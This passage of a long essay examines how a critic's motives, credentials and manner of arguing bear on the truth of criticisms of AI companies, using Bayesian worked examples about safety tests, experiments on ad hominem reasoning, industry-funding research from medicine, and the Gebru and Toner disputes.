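Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* gives a fairly precise answer to Walton's question about relevance. Yudkowsky imagines a man, Arthur, listening to four people. Barry, a famous geologist, makes a surprising statement about rocks without giving reasons, and Arthur thinks it 90 per cent likely to be true. Charles, a 14-year-old delinquent who has psychotic episodes, makes an equally surprising statement, and Arthur gives it 10 per cent. David makes a surprising statement about physics with a detailed explanation and references, and Arthur gives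 it 90 per cent. Ernie supports his claim with an argument that contains several leaps of faith, saying that nobody could give a better one, and Arthur gives the claim 10 per cent.

Arthur then asks for the information he was missing. Barry and Charles give equally good, full technical arguments, with references that check out. David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials. Arthur now finds Barry hardly more credible than Charles, but he still finds David far more credible than Ernie. Once Arthur knows the argument, he learns little more from the speaker's standing, but he can still learn a lot from the argument when he already knows the speaker's standing.

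Yudkowsky explains this with a garden sprinkler. It runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs there is a 90 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance is 9 per cent. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 per cent, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. Expert opinion works in a similar way. When something is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts come to believe it because of those arguments. The expert's belief is useful as a sign that good arguments exist. If you already have the arguments, you no longer need the sign:

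P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Once we know the argument, learning that the expert believes the claim does not change its probability. Yudkowsky says that in this case the argument "screens off" the expert.

A critic's motives, like her credentials, matter when a claim relies on her word. They are irrelevant to the earlier critic's calculation about repeated attacks, which others can check, but relevant to her testimony about deleted results. Most real criticisms contain both checkable arguments and testimony, so before bringing up a critic's motives, a company should say which part of her criticism relies on her word.

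Yudkowsky admits that hearers can never entirely do without authority. A good authority is more likely to know of evidence on the other side, and hearing the evidence a weaker authority considered can't make up for what that authority may have missed. Some steps in an argument also depend on a sense of plausibility that takes decades to acquire. And a hearer who can't follow an argument may be impressed by it but can't judge it.

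Readers disagreed about how often these conditions hold. One replied that people seldom give full technical cases to audiences who can follow them, and that the arguments people do give are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people generally defer to authority too much. In 2024 another reader argued that many people now defer too little. He said that popular cranks debate better than most experts, and that their audiences wrongly think they can judge a technical argument. Someone who checks only part of an argument may miss a flaw that ruins it. Yudkowsky himself named global warming as a subject on which amateurs do better by choosing whom to trust than by checking the evidence.

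The dispute over Amodei's essay is also hard for an outsider to check. A reader can follow the argument that power helps with nearly every goal, but judging whether training produces systems that reason this way depends partly on technical experience. Most readers will have to rely on someone else's judgment, and the people with the relevant experience disagree.

### What a motive does to a witness's word

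Suppose that a fifth of all safety tests are faulty. A witness who saw one of them says that it was faulty, and nobody else can check. If she is neutral, she reports a fault 80 per cent of the time when there is one and 10 per cent of the time when there isn't. If she has a motive to harm the company, she reports one 90 per cent of the time when it is there and 60 per cent of the time when it isn't. (All these figures are invented.) In 1,000 tests there would be 200 faulty ones, and the reports would divide like this:

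| Witness | Reports about the 200 faulty tests | Reports about the 800 sound tests | Chance that a report is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 160 | 80 | 160 ÷ 240, or 67% |
| Motivated | 180 | 480 | 180 ÷ 660, or 27% |

The same report therefore raises the chance of a fault from 20 per cent to 67 per cent if the neutral witness makes it, but only to 27 per cent if the motivated one does. The difference comes from the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The neutral witness is eight times as likely to report a fault when there is one as when there isn't (0.8 ÷ 0.1), while the motivated witness is only one and a half times as likely (0.9 ÷ 0.6).

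Even so, the motivated witness's report is some evidence of a fault. It would be worthless only if she were equally likely to make it whether or not there was a fault. It would be evidence that the test was sound only if she were more likely to report a fault when there was none than when there was one, and hardly anyone behaves like that. So a company can reasonably say that a hostile witness has added little, but it would be wrong to conclude from her hostility that its test was sound.

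An unfair accusation can also do harm. On the same figures, if a company persuades people that a neutral witness has a grudge, they will put the chance of a fault at 27 per cent when her report justifies 67. If Yap is right, some of them will stay closer to 27 even after they learn that the accusation was false.

Now suppose the witness hands over the test log and an independent engineer examines it. The engineer confirms a real fault 95 per cent of the time and wrongly reports one 2 per cent of the time when there is none. If the engineer makes mistakes independently of the witness, a confirmed fault is 99 per cent likely to be real when the neutral witness reported it and 95 per cent likely when the motivated one did. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to about 4. If the engineer finds no fault, the chance that there is one falls to 9 per cent after the neutral witness's report and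 2 per cent after the motivated one's. A perfect check would close the gap, as Yudkowsky's formula requires.

A motivated witness can also give strong evidence by reporting no fault. If the neutral witness finds no fault in a test, the chance of one falls from 20 per cent to 5. The same report from the motivated witness lowers it almost as much, to 6 per cent, because she would usually have complained if she could. A company that wants to reassure the public could therefore gain a lot by letting a hostile critic inspect its tests.

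The same reasoning applies to a company's own staff. A tester whose bonus depends on a model's release might declare a test sound 90 per cent of the time when it is sound and 60 per cent of the time when it is faulty. If the chance of a fault was 20 per cent beforehand, his approval would lower it only to 14 per cent. Anyone who discounts the hostile witness because of her motives should discount this tester too.

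In a real dispute, nobody knows these percentages. Learning that a rival's investor funds a witness doesn't tell you that she reports faults in 60 per cent of sound tests. Her earlier reports would be better evidence than her funding, if other people had checked them. Her motive may also make her a better investigator. In the example, the motivated witness catches 90 per cent of the real faults and the neutral witness only 80, as we might expect if a hostile critic searches harder. A company that wanted to find its own mistakes could use such critics, provided that someone neutral decided which of their reports were right.

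### Selective reporting

If anyone can verify a log, there is little reason to suspect the critic of lying about it, but readers still can't tell why she released that log and not another. Suppose a sound model takes 20 safety tests, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of failing it by mistake. Its chance of passing all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so a critic who looks through the results will find at least one failure about 64 per cent of the time. If she publishes only the log of one failure, every independent engineer who checks it will agree that the model failed that test. This is selective reporting, which means presenting true evidence chosen because it favours one side.

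How much a published failure should worry people depends on how the critic found it. For example, suppose that an unsafe model would fail each test 30 per cent of the time, that the test results are independent, and that the model had a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe before anyone saw a result.

| What people learn | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Someone picked one test at random, and the model failed it | 60% |
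| A critic looked through all 20 results for a failure and found one | 28% |
| The model failed exactly one test out of 20 | Less than 1% |
| The model failed three out of 20 | 23% |
| The model failed six out of 20 | 99% |

The published log could be the same in all five cases. When a critic has searched for a failure, finding one means little, because she would probably have found one in a safe model too. A single failure out of 20 is reassuring, because an unsafe model would have failed six on average.

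A critic's motive is a good reason to ask for the other 19 results, but not to ignore the one she published. The rest might show that the model failed six tests. Or she might reply that she had time for only one test and chose it at random, in which case her evidence is stronger than it looked, and the chance that the model is unsafe rises from 28 per cent to 60 per cent. If she has the other results and won't release them, people can reasonably assume that she searched for a failure.

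Often, though, the critic never had the other 19, because a leak or brief access gave her only one. The company has the rest, and it can't fairly accuse her of cherry-picking while it withholds the results that would show whether she did.

Companies can select evidence too. An unsafe model in this example would pass 14 of the 20 tests on average, so its maker could truthfully report 14 passes and leave out the six failures. Outsiders can guard against this by asking a company to announce its tests in advance and publish every result. The same rule would work for critics who run their own tests.

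Yudkowsky's remark about evidence on the other side also applies to motivated speakers. He was thinking of a weaker authority who doesn't know about that evidence, but a motivated speaker might know about it and leave it out. An argument screens off the speaker only if the hearer has all of it, including what counts against it, and a motive is a reason to suspect that something is missing. Selective quotation raises the same problem. Someone who attacks a weak man can quote real people accurately, but readers can't tell how typical those people are unless they know whom the writer left out.

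### Can it be reasonable to ignore an argument?

Merton, Lewis and Yudkowsky all assume that people should examine an argument if they can. The blogger Benjamin Hoffman questioned this assumption in *Defense against Discourse* (2017), a response to a dispute over an article by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. O'Neil had divided futurists into four types by whether they were optimists or pessimists and whether they believed in a singularity, a point at which machines overtake humanity and transform the world. She wrote about their backgrounds and incentives and hardly discussed their reasons.

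Scott Alexander complained that she never argued for any view of the future. In his paraphrase, she rejects three of the types because many of their members are white men who have never experienced oppression. She then concludes that the fourth, which includes more women, gay men and people of colour, must be right that there will be no singularity and the future will be bad.

Hoffman accepted that O'Neil had not engaged with the futurists' arguments and that this was a problem, but he thought she might have had good reason. He said Alexander lives among people who mean what they argue and will change their lives because of it. Most people, he said, usually hear abstract arguments from people who are trying to build a coalition, by recruiting allies or showing which side they are on. Taking such speech at face value would make listeners easy to manipulate, so they learn to ask whether the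 speaker is a friend.

Hoffman's main evidence was about AI. When OpenAI announced its mission, he wrote, nearly every credible argument about AI risk implied that the mission was exactly the wrong one. Anyone who had used those arguments to predict the behavior of people worried about AI would have been badly mistaken. He also cited an exchange between Wei Dai, a computer scientist, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Dai imagined future systems that could produce the most convincing possible argument for any conclusion a user chose. Christiano thought people might come to see it as risky for a browser to display text from an untrusted source. Hoffman suggested that most people already live in such a world.

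The source of a criticism can affect how much evidence it provides. Suppose the members of a coalition would say that a model is unsafe 90 per cent of the time whether or not it was, because saying so is how they recognise each other. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so their saying it gives us no evidence about whether the model is safe. Similarly, if a speaker can argue equally well for true and false conclusions, and the audience can't find the flaws in the arguments for the false ones, a convincing argument gives that audience no more reason to believe the conclusion than the speaker's word alone.

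But if the ratio is 1, belief should stay where it was. A 20 per cent chance that the model is unsafe remains 20 per cent. This reasoning doesn't justify concluding that the coalition is wrong, or that the opposite coalition is right, and Alexander accused O'Neil of reaching that kind of conclusion. Similarly, one reader of Hoffman's essay said that it can be sensible to refuse to be persuaded by an argument you can't judge, but that O'Neil had not claimed she couldn't judge these arguments and had confidently stated her own view.

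Hoffman defended her by saying that she had openly described her article as a study of the people involved. She wanted readers to understand the futurists' motives before a political struggle over whose vision of the future would win. Those motives are a fair subject, and the futurists' backgrounds are good evidence about them, but much weaker evidence about whether there will be a singularity. Hoffman's example of OpenAI has the same limit. It suggests that an organisation's arguments can be a poor guide to its actions, but not that the arguments were bad. In fact, Hoffman relied on them when he judged that the mission was wrong.

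The most serious objection is that his approach could protect any belief from any criticism. A company could decide that safety critics say alarming things to raise money and stay in favour with one another, and stop reading their work. The critics could decide that everything a company publishes about safety is marketing. Each side would then have a reason to dismiss whatever the other said next, including any protest that this was unfair. Lewis's question applies to both. If all speech serves a coalition, so does their own. If only some does, they need a way to tell which, and that requires looking at what people say.

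Hoffman called the attitude "almost a fully general defense against discourse" and found it very sad. He didn't think scolding people for bad reasoning would make them give it up. Instead, he wanted speakers who deserve trust to prove it with costly signals, which are actions too damaging for an untrustworthy speaker to take. For example, a company might let a hostile evaluator choose its safety tests and publish the results without asking permission. A critic might announce before a test what result would make her withdraw her objection.

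Such signals can also help to show when ignoring an argument is reasonable. Suppose a company ignores a group because other people checked its past warnings and found that it had objected to sound tests as often as to faulty ones. A run of accurate warnings, or a log that an independent engineer could confirm, would give the company a reason to listen again. If the company would ignore those too, it is no longer responding to the group's record, and it would ignore even a true warning.

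## What do experiments show about bias in sources and in readers?

The hostile witness who reported faults in 60 per cent of sound safety tests was a made-up example, but researchers have measured real cases. Psychologists have tested how much less people believe a claim when they learn that the speaker stands to gain from it, and medical researchers have compared thousands of drug trials to see how much the results depend on who paid. Objections to a critic's motives do little harm if people discount an interested source about as much as its interest distorts its reports. If people discount it much more than that, a company can discredit a true criticism by mentioning the critic's funding.

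### What a motive does to readers

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, asked people to rate scientific claims attributed to named scientists. One claim was that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The researchers made up the claims or chose obscure ones so that nobody would already have a firm opinion. Each person rated six claims without criticism and six followed by a sentence of criticism, with 12 other items mixed in to hide the purpose. The scale ran from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose), and the researchers told people to judge the truth of the claim, not the scientist. The first experiment used 439 students at five American colleges, and the second used 199 American adults from an online panel.

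This is how far each kind of criticism lowered support for a claim, in points on the scale:

| Criticism of Dr Martinez | What it attacks | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| His study had no control group | Evidence | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| He fabricated data in this research | Evidence and conduct | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| He fabricated data in an earlier paper | Past conduct | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The powder's maker has paid him as a consultant for over eight years | Motive | 0.59 | 0.83 |
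| His degree is from a university with very low standards | Competence | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Many researchers in his field think he is sloppy | Competence | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The two remarks about competence had no detectable effect. The other four had moderate effects, and Barnes and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among those four in either experiment. Consultancy fees counted against a claim about as heavily as the lack of a control group, which is needed to tell whether the powder's users got less cancer than other people. This was contrary to the researchers' prediction that attacks on the evidence would do more damage than purely personal ones.

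This doesn't show that the participants were unreasonable. They never saw Dr Martinez's data, so they had only his word, and a motive is relevant to whether they should trust it. Any one of the four stronger remarks may also have been enough to make them set his word aside, so that a second criticism could reduce their trust little further. Barnes and colleagues suggest this as a reason why fabricated data did no more harm than a missing control group. The ratings are consistent with that. The students gave one of the claims an average of 3.03 when it appeared alone. If the average change of 0.59 applied to that claim, its rating would move to 3.62, close to the scale's midpoint of 3.5. So, on average, the motive seems to have left people undecided rather than convinced that the claim was false.

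The experiment didn't test the situation that matters most in disputes about AI, in which people read an argument they can check and then learn about the speaker's motive. But its result for competence suggests that, if the public reacts as these participants did, Altman's and Amodei's remarks about critics who don't work closely with the technology harm a critic less than a remark about who pays her. This is only a guess, because a lack of practical experience is not quite the same as a poor degree. Scientists may also react differently. Barnes and colleagues cite an earlier study in which scientists considered a researcher's methods much more important to his credibility than his funding.

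People disapprove of personal attacks when researchers ask about them directly. According to a review by Lillo-Unglaube, Canales-Johnson and colleagues (2014), *Toward an experimental account of argumentation*, they rate plain abuse as the least reasonable kind and the tu quoque (a charge of hypocrisy) as the most acceptable. But they are more tolerant of an attack that looks like a challenge to someone's authority. In one dialogue, a museum curator says that a renovated building is safe to reopen, and a journalist replies that a curator may know about art but not about building safety. The curator had not claimed expertise in safety, so the reply was a disguised personal attack. Participants rated such replies as neither reasonable nor unreasonable. This may help explain why people condemn personal attacks in experiments but often seem not to notice them in ordinary conversation, a puzzle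 described in *The disguised 'abusive ad hominem' empirically investigated* (2012).

### Readers who can check the methods

Doctors who read about a drug trial have more information than Dr Martinez's audience, because the report describes how the researchers ran the trial. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, tested whether knowing who funded a trial still affects them. They gave 269 specialists in internal medicine summaries of trials of three made-up drugs. They randomly varied each trial's rigour, through features such as sample size, dropout rate and whether patients and doctors knew who was getting the drug. They also varied what the summary disclosed about funding.

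The doctors had more confidence in the rigorous trials and were more willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. But whatever a trial's quality, they were less willing to believe it and act on it if a drug company had paid for it. They also rated its methods as less rigorous. According to NEJM Clinician, they had the most confidence in trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency.

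The effect on the rating of the methods is the most troubling one for AI disputes, because it suggests that a motive can lower people's opinion of the part of a case they can check. The doctors could reply that a summary leaves things out, and that they trusted a company less to include everything important. The result worried Kesselheim and colleagues. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) quotes their view that a trial's rigour, not its funding, should be a main reason for believing it. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) took the doctors' side. It also says the experiment was weakened because the doctors knew that the trials were imaginary and that the researchers were studying the role of funding. Some of them may have been more suspicious than they would be in their own practice.

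Two later experiments make it uncertain how much experts discount a study because of who paid for it. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosing funding or conflicts of interest had a large effect on their confidence in a trial's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists read a summary of a trial of an imaginary antipsychotic, and disclosing industry funding made no difference to how reliable or relevant they thought it was. The researchers called the discrepancy between this result and the psychiatrists' attitudes to the drug industry striking. Psychiatrists with more scientific experience found the trial less credible, while those who took drug-company money or received visits from its sales representatives found it more credible. These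 were correlations, so the visits may not have caused the trust. Neither experiment repeats Kesselheim's exactly, and there could still be a smaller effect.

A source's name can also raise people's opinion of its work. In 2017 Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin reported a test at a computer-science conference where some reviewers could see authors' names and affiliations and others could not. According to *The present and future of peer review*, reviewers who saw this information were significantly more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. Reviewers at a medical conference also favoured prestigious American institutions and English-speaking countries when they knew where the work came from. Reviewers at both conferences could read the work itself, so on Yudkowsky's account the name should have added little to their judgment.

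A source's effect on readers' judgments can be small. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* describes an experiment in which people who thought they were taking a speed-reading survey rated research summaries credited to rich or poor countries. On a 100-point scale, they rated the evidence in summaries credited to rich countries 1.35 points stronger on average, a difference that could be due to chance, and its relevance 4.5 points higher.

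### Do people discount by the right amount?

Other experiments compare people's judgments with calculations from probability theory. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012, *Because Hitler did it!*) studied the argument that a policy must be bad because Hitler favoured it. The argument's strength depends on how much more likely Hitler was to favour bad policies than good ones. In two of their experiments, they asked people to estimate the relevant probabilities, then calculated how convincing the argument should be given those estimates. In a third, they supplied the frequencies. People's ratings of the argument matched the calculations well.

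Bhatai and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, tested the rival theory that people treat a personal attack as a breach of the rules of discussion, so it should not change what they believe. They found that beliefs did change, and that people were extremely sensitive to whether the information about the speaker was relevant. They concluded that jurors probably can't ignore a witness's bad character when a judge tells them to. This supports Audrey Yap's worry that an attack keeps influencing people after they have recognised it as improper, but only partly, because Yap was concerned with attacks that people know to be irrelevant and the people in this study responded to relevance.

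These results are better evidence that people reason well than that they reach true conclusions. Hahn (2020) points out in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation* that probability theory can show whether beliefs are consistent with each other, but not whether the premises are true. Someone who wrongly thinks that safety critics say whatever their donors want could be consistent in discounting the critics' warnings and still be badly misled.

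Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, tested how people handle political bias. In their first study, 145 British participants read conversations in which James tells Anne that he has heard a new government policy will help or harm their country. His source is either the head of a policy research institute or a construction worker, and supports the government, supports the opposition or is neutral. The participants estimated how biased and how expert each source was, and then what Anne should believe. Young and de‐Wit used each person's estimates of bias and expertise to predict that person's answer about Anne. The predictions were broadly accurate, and the average answer was within 10 points out of 100 of the average prediction in every condition. A preregistered second study also supported the model.

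Young and de‐Wit set the conversations in an imaginary country to keep out the participants' political loyalties. People tend to attribute bias to those who disagree with them, and Young and de‐Wit mention that Republicans came to see the journal *Nature* as more biased after learning that it had endorsed Joe Biden. Their model shows how this can happen even when people reason correctly. Suppose a campaigner says a new AI model is unsafe. She is either an impartial expert who is always right or someone who would call any model unsafe. Two readers think these equally likely and differ only in how dangerous they thought the model was before she spoke.

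| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is unsafe, before her warning | 80% | 10% |
| The same chance after her warning | 89% | 18% |
| Chance that she is biased, before her warning | 50% | 50% |
| The same chance after her warning | 56% | 91% |

Both readers now think the model is more dangerous than they did before, but the second is also nearly certain that the campaigner is biased. If she then warns about another model that he also thinks is 10 per cent likely to be unsafe, he will raise his estimate only to 11 per cent. He has reasoned correctly from his starting point, so the only way to restore her credibility is to give him something he can check. The same would happen in reverse to a worried reader who hears a company say its model is safe.

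### How well does an interest predict the result?

The best evidence on biased sources comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Lundh and his co-authors pooled research comparing manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. Their 2017 update drew on 75 papers, which together covered more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

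Manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the evidence for the first figure as moderate-quality and for the second as low-quality. The evidence on harmful side effects was too limited to show a difference either way. Manufacturers' studies were also less likely than others to reach conclusions that agreed with their own results (a ratio of 0.83), which suggests that some of the bias enters when researchers write up their findings.

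Suppose that the two groups of studies tested comparable products and that all the extra favourable results were spurious. Then 1 ÷ 1.27, or about 79 per cent, of the manufacturers' favourable results would have been favourable under another sponsor too. That justifies some suspicion but not dismissal. The 79 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with treating a consultancy fee as seriously as a missing control group, though the comparison is rough, since 1.27 concerns sponsorship, Dr Martinez was a consultant, and a six-point scale doesn't convert neatly into probabilities. The true distortion might also be smaller than 1.27 suggests, because sponsors weren't assigned at random and a company may prefer to pay for trials of products that it has good reason to think will work.

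Differences in measured quality did not explain the gap. Cochrane found that manufacturers' studies were no worse than others in how they assigned patients to treatments, kept track of them or chose which outcomes to report. They were better at blinding, or keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the bias comes from something the standard checks miss. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers have no validated way to detect these biases. This supports the scepticism of the doctors in Kesselheim's experiment. If a study can pass every standard check and still be biased towards its sponsor, a reader who judges it only by its rigour will trust it slightly too much.

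Sponsors have many opportunities to influence a trial. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors entered the data without the involvement of the sponsor or a contract research firm in only one of these trials. Internal documents disclosed in lawsuits also show that some companies selectively reported favourable results and adjusted the interpretation of others.

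A later study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found a similar pattern in 409 prominent trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded by industry alone and in 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. There was no clear difference in this rate between trials that published their full protocol and trials that didn't. The percentages may be high partly because researchers cite successful trials more. Only five of the 409 trials counted as sharing their data, so outsiders could seldom repeat the analysis.

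The size of the bias varies between fields. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses an analysis of 206 publications about milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the study. Among the intervention studies, none of the 16 funded only by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 others. A reader who used the drug figures to judge research on soft drinks might well have trusted it too much, although these samples are small and odds ratios are a different measure from Cochrane's risk ratios.

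### From medicine to AI

The medical evidence applies most directly to an AI company's tests of its own products. Like a drug manufacturer, the company often designs the test, runs it, analyses the results and profits if they are good. The Cochrane review suggests that a well-designed test is not enough to rule out bias, and that outsiders should read the results themselves rather than rely on the company's summary. But the review can't show how large the bias in AI companies' tests is. Estimates of bias differ between drug and soft drink research, so a figure from another industry may not hold for AI.

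The evidence from drug trials applies much less well to forecasts. Medical researchers broadly agree on what makes a trial good, and many trials address nearly the same question, so reviewers can count how often each group of sponsors gets a favourable result. People who forecast the risk from AI mostly lack such a standard, as the dispute over Amodei's essay showed, and nobody can count how often past predictions about superintelligent AI came true. An executive's shares may well affect his forecast, but the drug trials don't show by how much, or whether his critics' forecasts are any better.

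The reviews offer little evidence about the critics' own interests, because they compare people who sell a product with people who don't. An institute whose donors are worried about AI differs from a university testing a drug. Its staff might exaggerate a danger to keep their funding, or they might have been worried before anyone paid them. A company that cites the Cochrane review against such an institute is citing evidence about sellers like itself.

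The reader experiments have a similar limit. Barnes used claims that nobody had an opinion about, and Young and de‐Wit invented a country, but many people who follow AI already have strong feelings about Altman, Amodei or Elon Musk. Their reactions when someone questions a person's motives may depend more on who that person is than these experiments could show.

For safety tests, at least, researchers could measure the bias directly. The company and outsiders would both have to test many models with the same questions and publish every result. Researchers could then count how often the company passed a model that the outsiders failed. If hostile critics and neutral engineers ran separate tests, researchers could also count how often the critics failed a model that the engineers passed.

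## What does an objection to how a critic argues establish?

A critic's funding can affect how much people should trust her word. Companies also object to how critics argue, and many of these objections have even less to do with whether a criticism is true.

| Objection | Does it bear on truth? | On the attention deserved? | On conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile tone | No | A little, since rude people take more patience to answer | Yes |
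| Wrong channel or bad timing | No | A little, since a late warning leaves less time to check it | Yes |
| No advance notice to the company | A little, since the company had no chance to correct factual mistakes | Hardly, since it can check them after publication | Yes, above all if publishing helps attackers |
| No agreed version of the argument | Hardly | Yes, since each version takes work to answer | No, since critics may disagree with each other |
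| Unfalsifiability | Partly | Yes, since nobody can settle the matter with a test | Only if the critic keeps changing the claim to escape refutation |
| Too little empirical evidence | Partly | Yes | Only if the critic pretends to have more |

When critics don't agree on one version of their argument, their case can look weaker than it is. Suppose they offer three independent arguments for the same danger, each with a 20 per cent chance of being sound, and any one would be enough to establish it. The chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. If a company completely refutes one argument, that chance falls only to 36 per cent.

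Calling a claim unfalsifiable is partly an objection to the claim itself, because it concerns how evidence relates to the claim. If a theory of AI risk predicts the same behaviour from today's chatbots as its rivals do, the likelihood ratio is 1, and nothing the chatbots do can support it. A company that points this out is criticising the critic's reasoning, and the critic can respond by naming an observation that would distinguish the theories. But a likelihood ratio of 1 is no reason to believe the theory less, so the company would be wrong to conclude that it is false because nobody can test it.

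Similarly, an objection about missing evidence is object-level if it asks for evidence for a particular premise, and procedural if it refuses to consider any argument that isn't an experiment. The critic in the earlier example needed no experiment to do her arithmetic about repeated attacks, but she did need evidence that the attempts were independent, which is the premise the company disputed in its best reply. Amodei's complaint that the pessimists are too theoretical has elements of both kinds of objection.

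### Google and the paper on language models

In autumn 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and several others about the risks of large language models, the technology that chatbots now use. Google was already using a language model in its search engine. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes four of the risks. Training the models takes a lot of energy and money, and the training text is too vast for anyone to check for racism and sexism. Work on the models also draws effort away from research that might lead to real understanding of language, and their fluent text easily fools people. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that the paper contained no new experiments and that an academic who read it thought it "middle of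 the road".

In November a vice-president, Megan Kacholia, ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Within two weeks Gebru was out of the company. Google says she resigned, and she says it fired her.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, explained the decision in an email to staff, published in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He said that Google required two weeks to review a paper, but that the authors had given one day's notice and then submitted it without waiting for comments. He also said that the paper discussed bias and the environmental impact of large models but ignored too much relevant research, including recent work on reducing bias and later work that made the models much more efficient.

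The missed deadline is relevant only to conduct, since a paper has the same mistakes whether reviewers get it early or late. Even the complaint about conduct looks weak, because a Google employees' group, according to Vice, cited internal data showing that most approvals came right before the deadline and 41 per cent came after it. If the figures are right, Google often tolerated lateness, though they don't show whether it was as tolerant of papers that criticised its products.

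The complaint about missing research addresses the substance of the paper. Gebru and her co-authors cited a study which estimated that training one model by an especially demanding method would release 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, about as much as five American cars produce in their lifetimes. The same study estimated 1,438 pounds for a version of Google's own model, BERT, less than a four-hundredth as much. Because emissions depend so heavily on the method, newer methods could change how worried a reader should be, and Dean was entitled to bring them up. But energy was only one of the four risks. More efficient training wouldn't help anyone check the training text, or stop fluent nonsense from fooling people.

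Dean may also have overstated what was missing. The draft had 128 references, and MIT Technology Review found that it mentioned work on making models smaller and cheaper and on measuring their bias, but argued that this work wasn't enough. Dean could still have been right that it left out the most recent studies. Bender said she was very open to adding references. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Simonite points out that authors normally respond to complaints about citations by revising their papers. The conference's reviewers later accepted this paper.

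Gebru says she tried to find out what to revise. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she had sought comments from people who build language models, use them or work on their biases, and from people likely to disagree with her. She had also mentioned the paper to Google's communications department and to Dean, who replied that he would learn from reading it. Kacholia later gave Gebru's manager a document of objections to read aloud to her but not send. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, it contained no specific edits. Its objections were that the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak, and that Google had designed all its uses of language models to avoid the problems.

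The last of these claims would have been a strong reply if Google could have supported it. Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page response that asked how she could revise the paper. Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or taken the names off it.

Gebru then offered to remove her name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team was settled. She also wrote to a mailing list of women colleagues, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and telling them to stop writing documents about diversity because it made no difference. Google rejected the offer, ended her employment at once and said parts of her email to colleagues did not reflect how a manager should behave.

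Google told Simonite that managers had been guarded about their feedback partly because they feared Gebru would spread it around the company. One colleague called her behaviour "very far outside the norm". These may be fair complaints about her conduct, and they could explain why Google kept its objections from her, but they don't make the objections stronger. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* warns that Simonite seems to have relied mainly on Gebru and her co-lead, so there may be more to the story. It nevertheless describes the published paper as so bland that it was hard to see why Google had minded.

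### Sam Altman and Helen Toner

In October 2023 Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board, published *Decoding Intentions* with two co-authors at a Georgetown University research centre. The paper is about how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. It praises Anthropic for holding back its model Claude until another company had released something similar, even though Anthropic lost an early lead. According to the paper, the delay let Anthropic avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

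Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner, according to the New York Times, which saw the email. He thought the paper was dangerous for OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as an academic work about how hard it is for the public to understand AI developers' intentions.

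In the parts of the email that the newspaper reported, Altman didn't deny that ChatGPT's release had led other companies to cut corners. He objected to Toner's conduct, and the objection has some force because directors usually raise such concerns in the boardroom first. But OpenAI's board ran a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity, not investors, so Toner could argue that speaking publicly was compatible with her job. If a director's criticism carries weight because directors know the company well, Altman's reason for objecting is also a reason for outsiders to listen to Toner.

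### Mechanize and the missing standard argument

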